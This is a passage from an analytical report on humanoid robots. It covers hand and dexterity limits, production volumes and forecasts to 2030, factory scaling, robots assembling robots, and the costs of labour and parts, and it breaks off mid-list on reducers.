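Optimus could also need days to learn a basic task, even though Tesla had collected hundreds of thousands of hours of training data, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). In 2024, Musk had predicted that a thousand or more Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by 2025.

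Fragile hands can make an otherwise good robot uneconomical. In the $30,000 example above, suppose a pair of hands costs $5,000 and lasts two months. Replacements then cost $30,000 a year, as much as the whole robot, and the cost per effective hour rises from $11 to $19. Every repair also cuts uptime. As a partial remedy, Tesla is working on a glove that contains the touch sensors, so technicians can swap worn sensors without replacing the hand.

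Chinese executives give similar accounts of their own machines. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has supplied robots to car factories since 2024 and says they are limited to simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task. In August 2026 Wang said the industry's "ChatGPT moment" was at least two to three years away, and possibly as many as ten.

Tang Wenbin, who heads the robotics company Yuanli Lingji, said at an industry panel in March that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working." Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving robots in single processes, and to start coordinating them across several tasks between 2028 and 2030.

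These executives have a strong incentive to exaggerate how well their products work, so the shortcomings they admit are more credible than the success rates they report. They mostly attribute those shortcomings to the robots' intelligence rather than to the robots' bodies. Tesla, unlike the others, seems to have a serious problem with both.

### The dispute about dexterity

If robots mainly lack intelligence, better AI may supply it. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, so such an AI would have to master spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. It would then need only a body, and Binder thinks existing robot bodies are good enough. The evidence includes remote-controlled machines and amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable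 and no sense of touch.

The first step in this argument is weaker than it looks, because an animator can spend a week on a movement, while a robot has a fraction of a second to respond when it senses a part slipping. An AI could be excellent at remote work but too slow to control a robot's hand directly. It might get around this by designing and training a fast controller, much as human engineers do now, but it would need the right training data.

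Brooks, a veteran roboticist whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, doubts that developers are collecting the right data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. They help a person feel an object's shape and notice when it starts to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Video records none of this, and remote-control systems usually capture only a crude version.

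Brooks illustrates the point with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

Brooks argues in part that machine learning has succeeded elsewhere by building on earlier work. Speech recognition, for example, drew on decades of telephone engineering, which had already established which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, and dismisses as fantasy the idea that they could match human workers within a few decades.

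Johansson's experiment gives some support to both of them. Without feeling in her fingertips, the woman worked at a quarter of her usual speed, but she still lit the match. At quarter speed, a robot in the earlier example would cost $21 per effective hour, less than a $30 worker, if it rarely needed help. But the woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a sense of force, and most robots have little of either. Amputees can also feel some of the pull on the cable that works the hook.

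Evidence from the training centre in Liuzhou fits poorly with Binder's view. People control the robots there, and even experienced trainers get only one usable movement in 50 attempts. The headsets and controllers may cause some of the failures, and a movement can complete a task without being clean enough to serve as training data. Even so, human intelligence does not yet guarantee that a humanoid will work well. Tesla's broken robot hands are also a hardware problem, and better AI would help only by designing stronger hands or using them more gently.

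Other recent results count against Brooks's forecast. CATL's robots handle flexible cables, and Aitu's handle slippery cloth. If the companies' figures hold up in daily use, robots with modest dexterity are already close to covering their cost in narrow jobs. Figure's result in unfamiliar homes also shows that robots can learn more from data about human behaviour than Brooks's argument might suggest. But it is a weak test of dexterity because, as Holson points out, folding a towel takes little force and a robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth.

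Brooks appears to be right about touch. His article singled out Figure and Tesla for relying on video. Figure's latest robots have touch sensors in their fingertips and cameras in their palms, and both feed into the network that controls the hands. Tesla's glove is another attempt to add touch.

The two positions are partly compatible, because Brooks is criticising current training methods and Binder is describing what a far more capable AI could do. Factories can also avoid some of the problem by changing the work. Besides fixing tools directly to robot arms, engineers could redesign connectors to click into place without a delicate touch. Such changes help most in new plants that make large numbers of the same product, and least in maintenance, where a technician may have to reach behind a machine and free a seized bolt by feel.

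## Producing humanoid robots in volume

A humanoid that could do a factory worker's job would change little until companies could make it in large numbers. They made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and will probably ship more than 50,000 in 2026. The world's carmakers build 50,000 vehicles in about five hours. But humanoid output has been doubling roughly every six months, and several companies are building or planning much larger plants.

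### How many humanoids companies make

Announcements about humanoid production variously report capacity, orders, units built or shipments. Capacity is what a plant could make in a year if everything worked as planned. Orders are promises to buy, which customers may cancel or spread over several years. Units built include robots the maker keeps for its own tests, while shipments usually cover only those that go to customers.

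The counts for 2025 are fairly close. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies produced about 16,000 humanoids. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same figure for installations. Omdia, another market-research firm, put shipments at roughly 13,000, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026).

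东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. Another quarter like the third would bring the year's total to about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure. At that rate, annual shipments would double about every seven months. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted over 22,000 robots, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a lower count of 19,100.

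Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, accounted for about three-quarters of first-half shipments. Many of these robots are small. Counterpoint Research (2026) names AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1 as the mainstays of the small-robot market, and the G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall. The count also includes wheeled robots, such as those made by Galbot, which ranked third. A total of 50,000 humanoids therefore includes far fewer than 50,000 that could take an adult's place on an assembly line.

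The gap between robots built and robots sold is hard to measure. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped about 5,200 in 2025, by Omdia's count, and 9,700 in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter sales and robots from earlier years must explain part of the difference, and the rest may be unsold stock or robots that AgiBot uses itself.

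Forecasts also differ in what they count. Morgan Stanley expects humanoid shipments in China to reach 446,000 a year by 2030. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) notes that the forecast counts only sales to outside customers and leaves out prototypes, trial units and robots for a company's own use. The same rule would exclude most of the robots Tesla has built so far.

### Plans for larger factories

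Tesla has the largest plans. It stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and converted the space to build its Optimus robots. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August, and Lambert reports that managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. The line's design capacity is a million a year, or about 20,000 a week.

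On 21 October, Tesla announced that it had started production and made its first commercial-quality humanoids. It gave no figures for output, orders or revenue, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Musk said that most of the line was in place but that reaching the full rate would take "a year, maybe longer", Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

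One reason is that some of the design is still changing. Another is that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Tesla can build robots only as fast as the slowest part arrives. A carmaker can buy wheels and windscreens from established suppliers, but for Optimus Tesla has had to develop new suppliers or make the parts itself. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk said on the second-quarter earnings call, according to AllMind's transcript.

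Few of the early robots will reach customers. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). At 1,000 robots a week, building them would take 10 to 20 weeks. Musk expects to start delivering to other companies around the end of 2027, roughly when he also expects large-scale production.

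If "large-scale" means the full 20,000 a week, output would have to double about every three months throughout 2027, even if Tesla first reaches 1,000 a week on time. With the Model 3 car, Musk aimed for 5,000 a week by the end of 2017. Tesla got there about six months late, roughly a year after the first cars came off the line, even though the Model 3 shared many kinds of parts with ordinary cars.

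Musk's record on Optimus is worse. In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build about 10,000 of the robots that year, but Electrek says Tesla missed that target entirely. He had also hoped for "high production" in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A few thousand robots a week by the end of 2027 would already be a very fast increase.

Tesla is also building a second Optimus plant in Texas, where it expects production to begin around summer 2027. The plant would make the next version, Optimus 4, with a target of 10 million robots a year, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That is about five times the number of cars Tesla sells a year. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla listed both Optimus lines as under construction and left their capacity blank.

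Figure has a smaller plant, BotQ, and has given more detail about it. The company says it went from building one Figure 03 robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. It did this with more than 150 networked workstations and 50 inspection points, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. Just over 80% of the robots passed final inspection.

The hourly rate measures how fast the line can run, not how many robots it makes in a year. A line that made one robot an hour without stopping would produce 8,760 a year and reach 1,000 in six weeks. But Figure, which introduced the Figure 03 in October 2025, didn't build its 1,000th until about November 2026, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*. The plant's first line has a planned capacity of 12,000 a year, and Figure wants to build 100,000 robots over four years. That averages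 25,000 a year, so Figure will need at least one more line of that size, and probably several. Koetsier also reports that each Figure 03 costs 90% less than the previous model, which may matter more to buyers than the line's speed.

Hyundai, the Korean carmaker that owns Boston Dynamics, plans an American factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. That is well below Musk's targets but more than AgiBot, the market leader, has ever built.

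| Company | Output so far | Planned capacity or target |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 20,000 built by September 2026 | – |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 | – |
| UBTech | About 1,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 | 5,000 of its Walker S series in 2026 |
| Figure | 1,000 Figure 03s built by November 2026 | 12,000 a year |
| Tesla | Several hundred a week in August 2026 | 1 million a year in California, 10 million in Texas |
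| Hyundai | – | 30,000 a year |

### What a new plant takes

Assembling humanoids is more like assembling cars than making chips. Denain and Rivière's main example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They estimate that a new robot plant in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, although ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. Putting up the building is easier than the work that follows, when engineers have to install and test precision equipment, work out the production process and train the staff.

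In the West, converting a car plant is quicker than building a new factory. Ford took eight to ten months to refit its factory of about 280,000 square metres in Louisville, Kentucky, for electric vehicles. Denain and Rivière give six to ten months for a full refit in the United States. Conversion would save little time in China, where companies can build from scratch almost as fast.

Tesla's Fremont factory fits this range. The company announced the start of robot production there less than six months after the last Model S, but Musk expects the line to take at least another year to reach its full rate. A planner can use the construction time to estimate when the first robots will appear, but reaching full output can then take twice as long as construction did.

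To estimate floor space, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a plant of about 6,500 square metres where Agility Robotics makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year. They assume the company will manage 60% of that, or about one humanoid per square metre a year. Car factories make slightly more than one vehicle per square metre a year.

At this density, a plant the size of Ford's in Louisville could make about 270,000 humanoids a year. Making ten million a year would take about 10 million square metres, or 20 plants as large as Tesla's in Texas. The world makes around 90 million vehicles a year, so this would be only about an eighth of the space that carmakers already use.

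The density is still a guess. RoboFab currently makes 150–500 robots a year, and the estimate assumes the same floor space could produce 12 to 40 times as many. The match with car factories makes the figure plausible, though no humanoid plant has come close to it.

The staffing estimate is less certain. Judging by battery and car factories, Denain and Rivière expect 20 such plants to need about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Agility plans to employ 500 people to make 10,000 robots a year. At that ratio, making 10 million a year would take 500,000 workers. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but to fit the estimate, each worker would have to make at least four times as many robots as Agility plans.

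### Lessons from wartime production

Robot makers have never faced a sudden surge in demand. Denain and Rivière therefore looked at industries that have, mostly in wartime, and compared how fast each grew before and after the surge. The last column of the table converts their growth figures into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
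| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small video-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

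In the cases they consider most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They apply this to an imagined breakthrough at the end of 2027 that makes robots very useful. They assume that by then companies are making humanoids at a rate of about 200,000 a year and doubling that rate every nine months. This starting point looks reasonable, because shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were already running at an annual rate of 64,000 and would need to double about every ten months to reach it.

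Doubling every nine months multiplies output by about 2.5 a year. The surge would raise that factor to 3.5–5.5. Three years at those rates would take annual output from 200,000 humanoids to roughly 9–34 million. Denain and Rivière give the range as 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The top of this range is hard to believe. It requires output to grow 5.5-fold every year for three years, and nothing in the table grew that fast, even when governments could order whole industries to change what they made. The method also multiplies a growth rate that is already unusually high because humanoid production started from almost nothing. But robots that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or rubber, so companies would have a stronger reason to solve each problem quickly.

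Denain and Rivière's second estimate is more convincing because it includes the time needed to build plants and expand the supply of parts. After a surge at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of production at full speed. On this basis, the researchers consider a rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5–10 million plausible if several rounds of factories open on schedule and suppliers make far more reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck and probably simpler hands.

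All of these figures depend on the breakthrough happening, and the researchers don't say how likely it is. The researchers also assume that people run the factories and do the work. Robots that could help build plants and make parts would speed up production, though probably only after companies had deployed the first few waves.

### When output could pass a million a year

A steady doubling time gives a simple way to compare these scenarios. If yearly output doubles every d months from 16,000 in 2025, the number of years it takes to reach a million is

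(d / 12) × log₂(1,000,000 / 16,000)

The logarithm is about 5.97, so output has to double almost exactly six times.

| Doubling time | Output in 2026 | Output in 2028 | Output in 2030 | First year above a million | Total built since 2025 passes a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64,000 | 1 million | 16 million | 2028 | 2028 |
| 12 months | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 | 2031 | 2030 |
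| 18 months | 25,000 | 64,000 | 161,000 | 2034 | 2032 |

Starting from Omdia's count of 13,000 instead of 16,000 delays the date by only two to five months. The doubling time matters far more, and a single good or bad year can change it.

Output in 2026 will probably be between the first two rows, closer to the first. If it keeps doubling about every seven months, it will pass a million a year in 2029. Four-legged robots may be a better guide to growth at larger volumes. Companies made about 81,000 of them in 2025, five times the number of humanoids, and output has been doubling every ten months. If humanoid output doubled at that pace, it would reach a million a year in 2030.

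Market forecasters expect slower growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts shipments of over 510,000 in 2030, almost exactly what a 12-month doubling time gives. TechNode reports a similar forecast of 500,000. These forecasts predict what customers will buy, whereas Denain and Rivière's 1.5–3 million is an estimate of what factories could make if demand were unlimited. Tesla's Fremont line alone would pass a million a year at its full rate, so Musk's schedule is much more optimistic than any of these forecasts.

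### What could break the trend

Growth from a tiny base is a poor guide to growth from a large one. A company can increase production from a few hundred robots to a few thousand by hiring more people and renting more space, but going from 500,000 to a million takes new plants and suppliers. Production of industrial robot arms is about 570,000 a year and now takes around eight years to double, although China's factory boom in the 2010s set off new growth after a long plateau.

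Frequent design changes could also slow production. In September 2026, Lambert reported that the Optimus robots Tesla was building were not the version it planned to sell, which still had to meet stricter durability standards. A company that installs expensive automated equipment before settling the design may have to replace much of that equipment, but one that waits will have to rely on slower manual assembly for longer.

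The biggest doubt is about demand. Denain and Rivière think most humanoids sold today do little useful work and are bought mainly for research or marketing. Counterpoint's figures support this, since entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in places like parks and shops. A theme park may want ten robots to draw a crowd, but it has no reason to double that number every six months.

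Demand for robots to collect training data is also uncertain. Developers buy or build them as an investment in better robots, and the money will run out if those take too long to arrive. Tesla can afford to wait longer than most, but 易 reports that Tesla's operating profit fell 56% in the third quarter of 2026 while its capital spending rose 110%.

The government bought everything wartime factories made, and their output fell sharply as soon as it stopped. Humanoid makers do not yet have such a customer, and so far they have found it easier to make more robots than to find industrial work for them. In its report on 2025, Counterpoint predicted that the total number of humanoids installed would pass 100,000 by 2027, and shipments are well on course for that. It also predicted that logistics, manufacturing and car plants would take 72% of humanoids in 2027, which is about four times their share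 in the first half of 2026.

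## Putting robots to work in the robot factory

A humanoid maker that struggles to find industrial customers can start by using its robots in its own factory. It controls the building, the tasks and the software there, and it doesn't have to persuade an outside manager to accept a machine that still makes mistakes. Several companies now advertise robots that build robots, but so far the humanoids in these plants mostly move boxes and parts.

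### The work in a humanoid plant

The table lists, in order, the steps a humanoid goes through in a plant, and draws mainly on two accounts. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) describes the factory that the Chinese company UBTech opened in Liuzhou in September 2026. Humanoid.guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise* covers a tour of the plant in Hayward, California, where 1X makes a home robot called NEO. For steps that neither account covers, the last column gives the usual practice in similar factories.

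| Step | What the work involves | Who or what does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading | Taking boxes off pallets and storing them | Humanoids, driverless forklifts and people at Liuzhou |
| Feeding parts | Sorting parts and bringing them to each workstation | NEO robots do some of this at Hayward, driverless carts at Liuzhou |
| Joint assembly | Winding motors and fitting them with gears, bearings and sensors | Automatic machines wind the motors at Hayward; elsewhere a mix of machines and people |
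| Wiring | Threading cables through the limbs and plugging them in | Mostly people |
| Final assembly | Joining limbs, body, head and battery, then fitting the covers | People, with robot arms and lifting aids at Liuzhou |
| Calibration | Measuring each joint's true position and aligning the cameras | Mostly software, once a person has set the robot up |
| Testing | Running every function and checking the surface for flaws | Mostly test equipment, with people to judge doubtful cases |
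| Packing | Crating the robot or moving it into storage | An automated store at Liuzhou; elsewhere mostly people |
| Repair | Finding a fault, opening the robot and replacing the part | People |

Moving materials is a sensible first job for a humanoid because the boxes come in standard sizes, dropping one rarely does much harm, and a worker can spot a wrong delivery before the part goes into a product.

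Joint assembly suits fixed machines better because a humanoid has many joints. A plant that makes 10,000 robots a year, each with 30 powered joints, has to assemble 300,000 joints. That is enough to keep specialized equipment in use, while a machine that fits one part per robot would be idle for most of the day. Wiring is harder for any machine, since cables bend and a technician often has to push them through a narrow gap by feel.

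### What the robots do today

Robots were helping to make robots long before anyone sold a humanoid. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial arms, has used its own arms to help build new ones for decades, and by the early 2000s parts of its factories could reportedly run unattended for weeks. Yet world production of robot arms takes about eight years to double. Automating the arm factory did not create new customers for arms or speed up the suppliers of castings and gears.

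At Liuzhou, UBTech's Cruzr humanoids unstack deliveries, stack boxes on pallets, load them and carry materials. They work with human operators, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Final assembly relies instead on robot arms that can safely share a workspace with people, powered lifting aids, driverless carts, and benches that rotate 360 degrees to give access to every side of the robot. A lifting aid needs someone to guide it, so people evidently still do part of the assembly. In its description of the plant, UBTech does not say how many people work there, so the share of labour hours that robots have taken over cannot be calculated.

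The plant can make 10,000 robots a year and finish one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). Together these figures imply

10,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 1,670 hours

of production a year. That is one eight-hour shift on about 208 days. If the line never stopped, it would make over 52,000 robots. The two figures are therefore consistent if UBTech plans to run a single shift and allows for some stoppages. It could probably raise output a good deal by adding shifts before it needed a second building.

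Each robot goes through more than four hours of tests, so a line that finishes six robots an hour needs room to test at least 24 at once. The automated store holds 112 robots, less than 19 hours of output at full speed. UBTech has little reason to hurry, though, because it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about as many as the new line could make in four weeks of single shifts.

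1X makes more of the robot itself. At Hayward, machines wind copper wire into motor coils and weld battery packs, and other stations make the hands and the tendons that move the limbs. *Humanoid Robot Factory Opens in California* (Weber, 2026) quotes a 1X vice president who describes the motor lines as fully automated. Those lines use purpose-built machines, while the NEO robots carry bins of gears and pulleys, sort parts and move materials between areas. People fit the outer covers and the soft suit.

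The carmaker Xpeng has the most impressive figure. TechNode's *Xpeng activates a production line for its humanoid robot* (2026) reports an automation rate of more than 80% in the line's "core processes", and says the first robot to come off it walked away by itself. How much of the total work is automated depends on what counts as core. If the core processes account for half of the labour, and Xpeng has automated 80% of that half and nothing else, people still do 60% of the work. Xpeng had not started volume production when it announced the line in September.

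### What happened to "Apollo to build Apollo"

Apptronik, a Texas company that makes a humanoid called Apollo, had the most explicit plan to use its robots to build more of them. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Jabil, a large contract manufacturer. Jabil would build Apollos and use them in its factories, including on the Apollo production lines, "paving the way for Apollo to build Apollo", as Oitzman (2025) reported in *Apptronik collaborates with Jabil to produce Apollo humanoid robots*.

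According to Circuits Assembly's *Apptronik and Jabil Collaborate to Scale Production of Apollo Humanoid Robots*, the jobs planned for Apollo were inspection, sorting, kitting (collecting all the parts for one product into a tray), delivery to the line, placing fixtures and sub-assembly. Most of these jobs support assembly workers, but in sub-assembly the robots would have put parts together themselves.

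Almost two years later, neither company appears to have reported an Apollo working on its own production line. But Apollos were helping in Mercedes-Benz factories by January 2026, where a typical task was pulling boxes from shelves and carrying them to a pallet, according to NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026). In July, Apptronik opened a site of about 8,400 square metres in Austin to collect training data, according to Abdullahi's *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (2026).

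In November Apptronik expanded an agreement with GXO, a logistics company. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that warehouse trials will begin in 2027 and that the first deployment should follow late that year. The companies will deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years only if Apollo meets agreed productivity and safety targets. Apollo still has to show that it can pick, pack and move boxes productively and safely, so sub-assembly is probably some way off.

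### Which tasks will probably be automated last

Repair is probably the hardest factory job to hand over to robots. An assembly robot can repeat one movement thousands of times, but a technician who opens a faulty humanoid may find a pinched cable, a cracked gear or a loose screw, and has to take the robot apart without damaging it. Software will probably take over much of the diagnosis before robots take over the physical work, since a humanoid records a lot of data about its own joints.

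Repair also makes up a larger share of the labour as other tasks disappear. At Figure's plant, just over 80% of robots passed final inspection. If a fifth of robots fail and each takes ten hours to fix, repair takes an average of two hours per robot. That is 2% of the labour in a plant that spends 100 hours on each robot, but a quarter in one that spends eight.

Maintaining the plant's own equipment is hard for similar reasons, because each machine breaks in its own way and a factory may have only one of its kind. Rebuilding the line for a new model also gives robots few examples to learn from, and humanoid makers have to do it often for now because they are still changing their designs.

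Wiring, hand assembly and soft covers should come somewhat earlier, partly because engineers can make these tasks easier through design. 1X has started to do this, with tooling that accepts parts only in the correct orientation and kits of modules that slide straight into each workstation. A limb with a single plug at the shoulder would need far less wiring in final assembly, although someone would still have to put the cables into the limb.

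### How much assembly labour costs

Automating all these tasks would save surprisingly little money. At 2,000 hours per worker, the plan that Agility Robotics announced in 2023 for 500 people to make 10,000 robots a year at RoboFab implies

500 × 2,000 / 10,000 = 100 hours

of labour per robot, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. For a robot that costs $30,000 to make, removing every hour of it would save a tenth.

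The saving is smaller in practice because the robots that replace the workers also cost money. The half-speed robot in the earlier example, at $10.67 per effective hour, could do the same work for about $1,070, which would cut the cost of the new robot by around 6%.

Parts affect the cost of a robot far more than assembly labour does. The parts for one Digit cost about $150,000 at commercial launch, according to Agility's stock-market filing, cited in Sankar (2026), *Agility Robotics*. Agility expects this to fall to $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000. That total reduction of $120,000 per robot is 40 times the cost of assembly labour.

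RoboFab's ratio is only a plan. Agility expects to have about 800 of its latest Digits in operation in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*), so the plant is unlikely to make 10,000 a year this decade. Agility testified to the US Senate that its entire workforce was just over 300 people, fewer than the 500 it planned for RoboFab alone.

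Other estimates of assembly labour are even lower. Denain and Rivière expect that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, which works out at 8 to 24 hours of labour per robot.

| Basis | Robots a year | Staff | Hours per robot | Cost at $30 an hour | Share of a $30,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's plan for RoboFab | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | $3,000 | 10% |
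| 1X's Hayward plant at planned output | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | $1,200 | 4% |
| Denain and Rivière, upper estimate | 10 million | 120,000 | 24 | $720 | 2.4% |
| Denain and Rivière, lower estimate | 10 million | 40,000 | 8 | $240 | 0.8% |

The Hayward row is based on the assumption that 1X can reach its planned output with only the 200 or so workers it has announced. That may be optimistic, since the same staff also make many of the parts.

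Much of the gap between Denain and Rivière's range and RoboFab comes from how they made their estimate. They started from the 2,000 people it takes to build one of Tesla's giant factories and multiplied by 20 factories, rather than adding up the tasks in building a humanoid. Battery plants need about as many people to run them as to build them, and car plants need two or three times as many. Each factory, making half a million humanoids a year, would therefore have 2,000 to 6,000 staff, or one worker for every 80 to 250 square metres of floor, compared with one for every 13 in Agility's plan.

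Larger plants also have an economic reason to use less labour per robot. Suppose a $1 million machine saves five minutes of work on each robot. In a plant that makes 10,000 robots a year, it saves about $25,000 a year and takes 40 years to pay for itself. In a plant that makes 500,000, it saves $1.25 million a year and pays for itself in under ten months. A big plant can afford hundreds of such machines, and none of them needs to be humanoid or very intelligent.

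The upper estimate of 24 hours seems more realistic than the lower one because it is based on car plants rather than battery plants. If it is right, ordinary factory automation will remove about three-quarters of the labour in Agility's plan before humanoids do any of the work. The labour left for humanoids would be worth about $720 per robot built.

### Where the loop has to close

Assembly labour wouldn't limit the speed of replication much either. The robot in the earlier example provides 3,504 effective hours a year. If it could do every task in the plant, it would complete the 100 hours of work needed to build another robot in about ten days. With an unlimited supply of finished parts, the number of robots could double every ten days, and 1,000 robots would become a million in about 15 weeks. No supplier could deliver motors, gears and chips that fast, so the supply of parts would limit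 the pace.

Companies can already increase robot assembly very quickly with human workers. The Chinese maker PrimeBOT raised its daily assembly capacity from 10 humanoids to 240 in 37 days, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). It also finished its 10,000th robot two weeks after its 5,000th. That averages more than 350 a day, well above the stated capacity, so the figures may cover different production lines. Either way, assembly could not have grown so fast if it had depended on scarce machines or rare skills.

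Assembly doesn't take much capital either. According to Sankar, Agility plans to spend about $8 million on buildings and equipment from 2026 to 2028, a figure kept down by the factory it already has. The parts for its first 1,000 robots would cost far more, $150 million at launch prices.

Most of the human work that goes into a humanoid therefore happens outside the plant that assembles it. For the industrial base to reproduce itself, robots would have to take over most of the jobs at the plant's suppliers, at the toolmakers that equip those suppliers, and on factory construction sites.

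## Automating the suppliers: precision parts, magnets, machine tools and chips

A humanoid's suppliers range from workshops that sew covers to the most expensive factories in the world. A self-replicating industrial base must be able to make everything they supply, because one missing part can prevent a robot from being built. The hardest parts to supply are those that few companies can make, which aren't always the most expensive.

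### What a humanoid is made of

Humanoid designs differ so much that there is no standard parts list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot components, partly for this reason and partly because supply-chain data are poor.

Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid would cost about $35,000 if most of them came from China. The design has 16 rotary actuators, which turn a joint directly, and 14 linear actuators, which push and pull on a limb. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts that the cost will fall below $17,000 by 2030. The table applies its forecast of cost shares to a $17,000 robot.

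| Part | Share of cost | Cost | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear actuators | 27% | $4,600 | Motors, roller screws, bearings, force sensors |
| Rotary actuators | 24% | $4,100 | Motors, reducers, bearings, position sensors |
| Hands | 19% | $3,200 | Miniature motors and gears, tendons, touch sensors |
| Control system | 10% | $1,700 | Processors, memory, circuit boards |
| Cameras and other sensors | 4% | $700 | Lenses, image chips, motion sensors |
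| Battery and power | 4% | $700 | Lithium-ion cells, power electronics |
| Other | 12% | $2,000 | Probably mostly the frame, wiring and covers |

If the robot still has 16 rotary actuators, each can cost only about $255, which looks ambitious. Leaderdrive, China's leading maker of strain-wave reducers, sold 425,000 of them in 2025 on total revenue of 571 million yuan, or about $86 million, according to CFi.CN's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026). Its revenue per reducer was therefore at most about $200. A robot maker paying $200 would have about $55 left for the motor, electronics and sensors in each joint.

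The cost of making a humanoid today varies widely with the model and where its parts come from. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, estimate that Unitree earns a 67% gross margin on its small G1 humanoid at a price of $27,300, so each one costs about $9,000 to make. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* puts the cost of an Optimus above $60,000 in the second half of 2026, with nearly a fifth of the parts bill going to the hands. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) puts the parts for an earlier Optimus at $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them.

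Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* that cheap motors and reducers can drive a demonstration robot but are not good enough for real jobs. High-quality ones can cost up to ten times as much, and the most sophisticated hands cost more than $70,000.

### How reducers, screws and motors work

Electric motors work best at thousands of turns a minute, while a knee or an elbow has to move slowly and with great force. A reducer trades speed for torque, or turning force. With a ratio of 100:1, the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor, with almost 100 times the torque after friction. Humanoids use three main types:

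- In a planetary reducer, a central "sun" gear drives several "planet" gears around the inside of a toothed ring. The ratio is 1 + R/S, where R and S are the numbers of teeth on the ring and the sun, so a 72-tooth ring and an 18-tooth sun give 5:1. This type is efficient and sturdy, but gaps between the teeth leave a little play in the joint.
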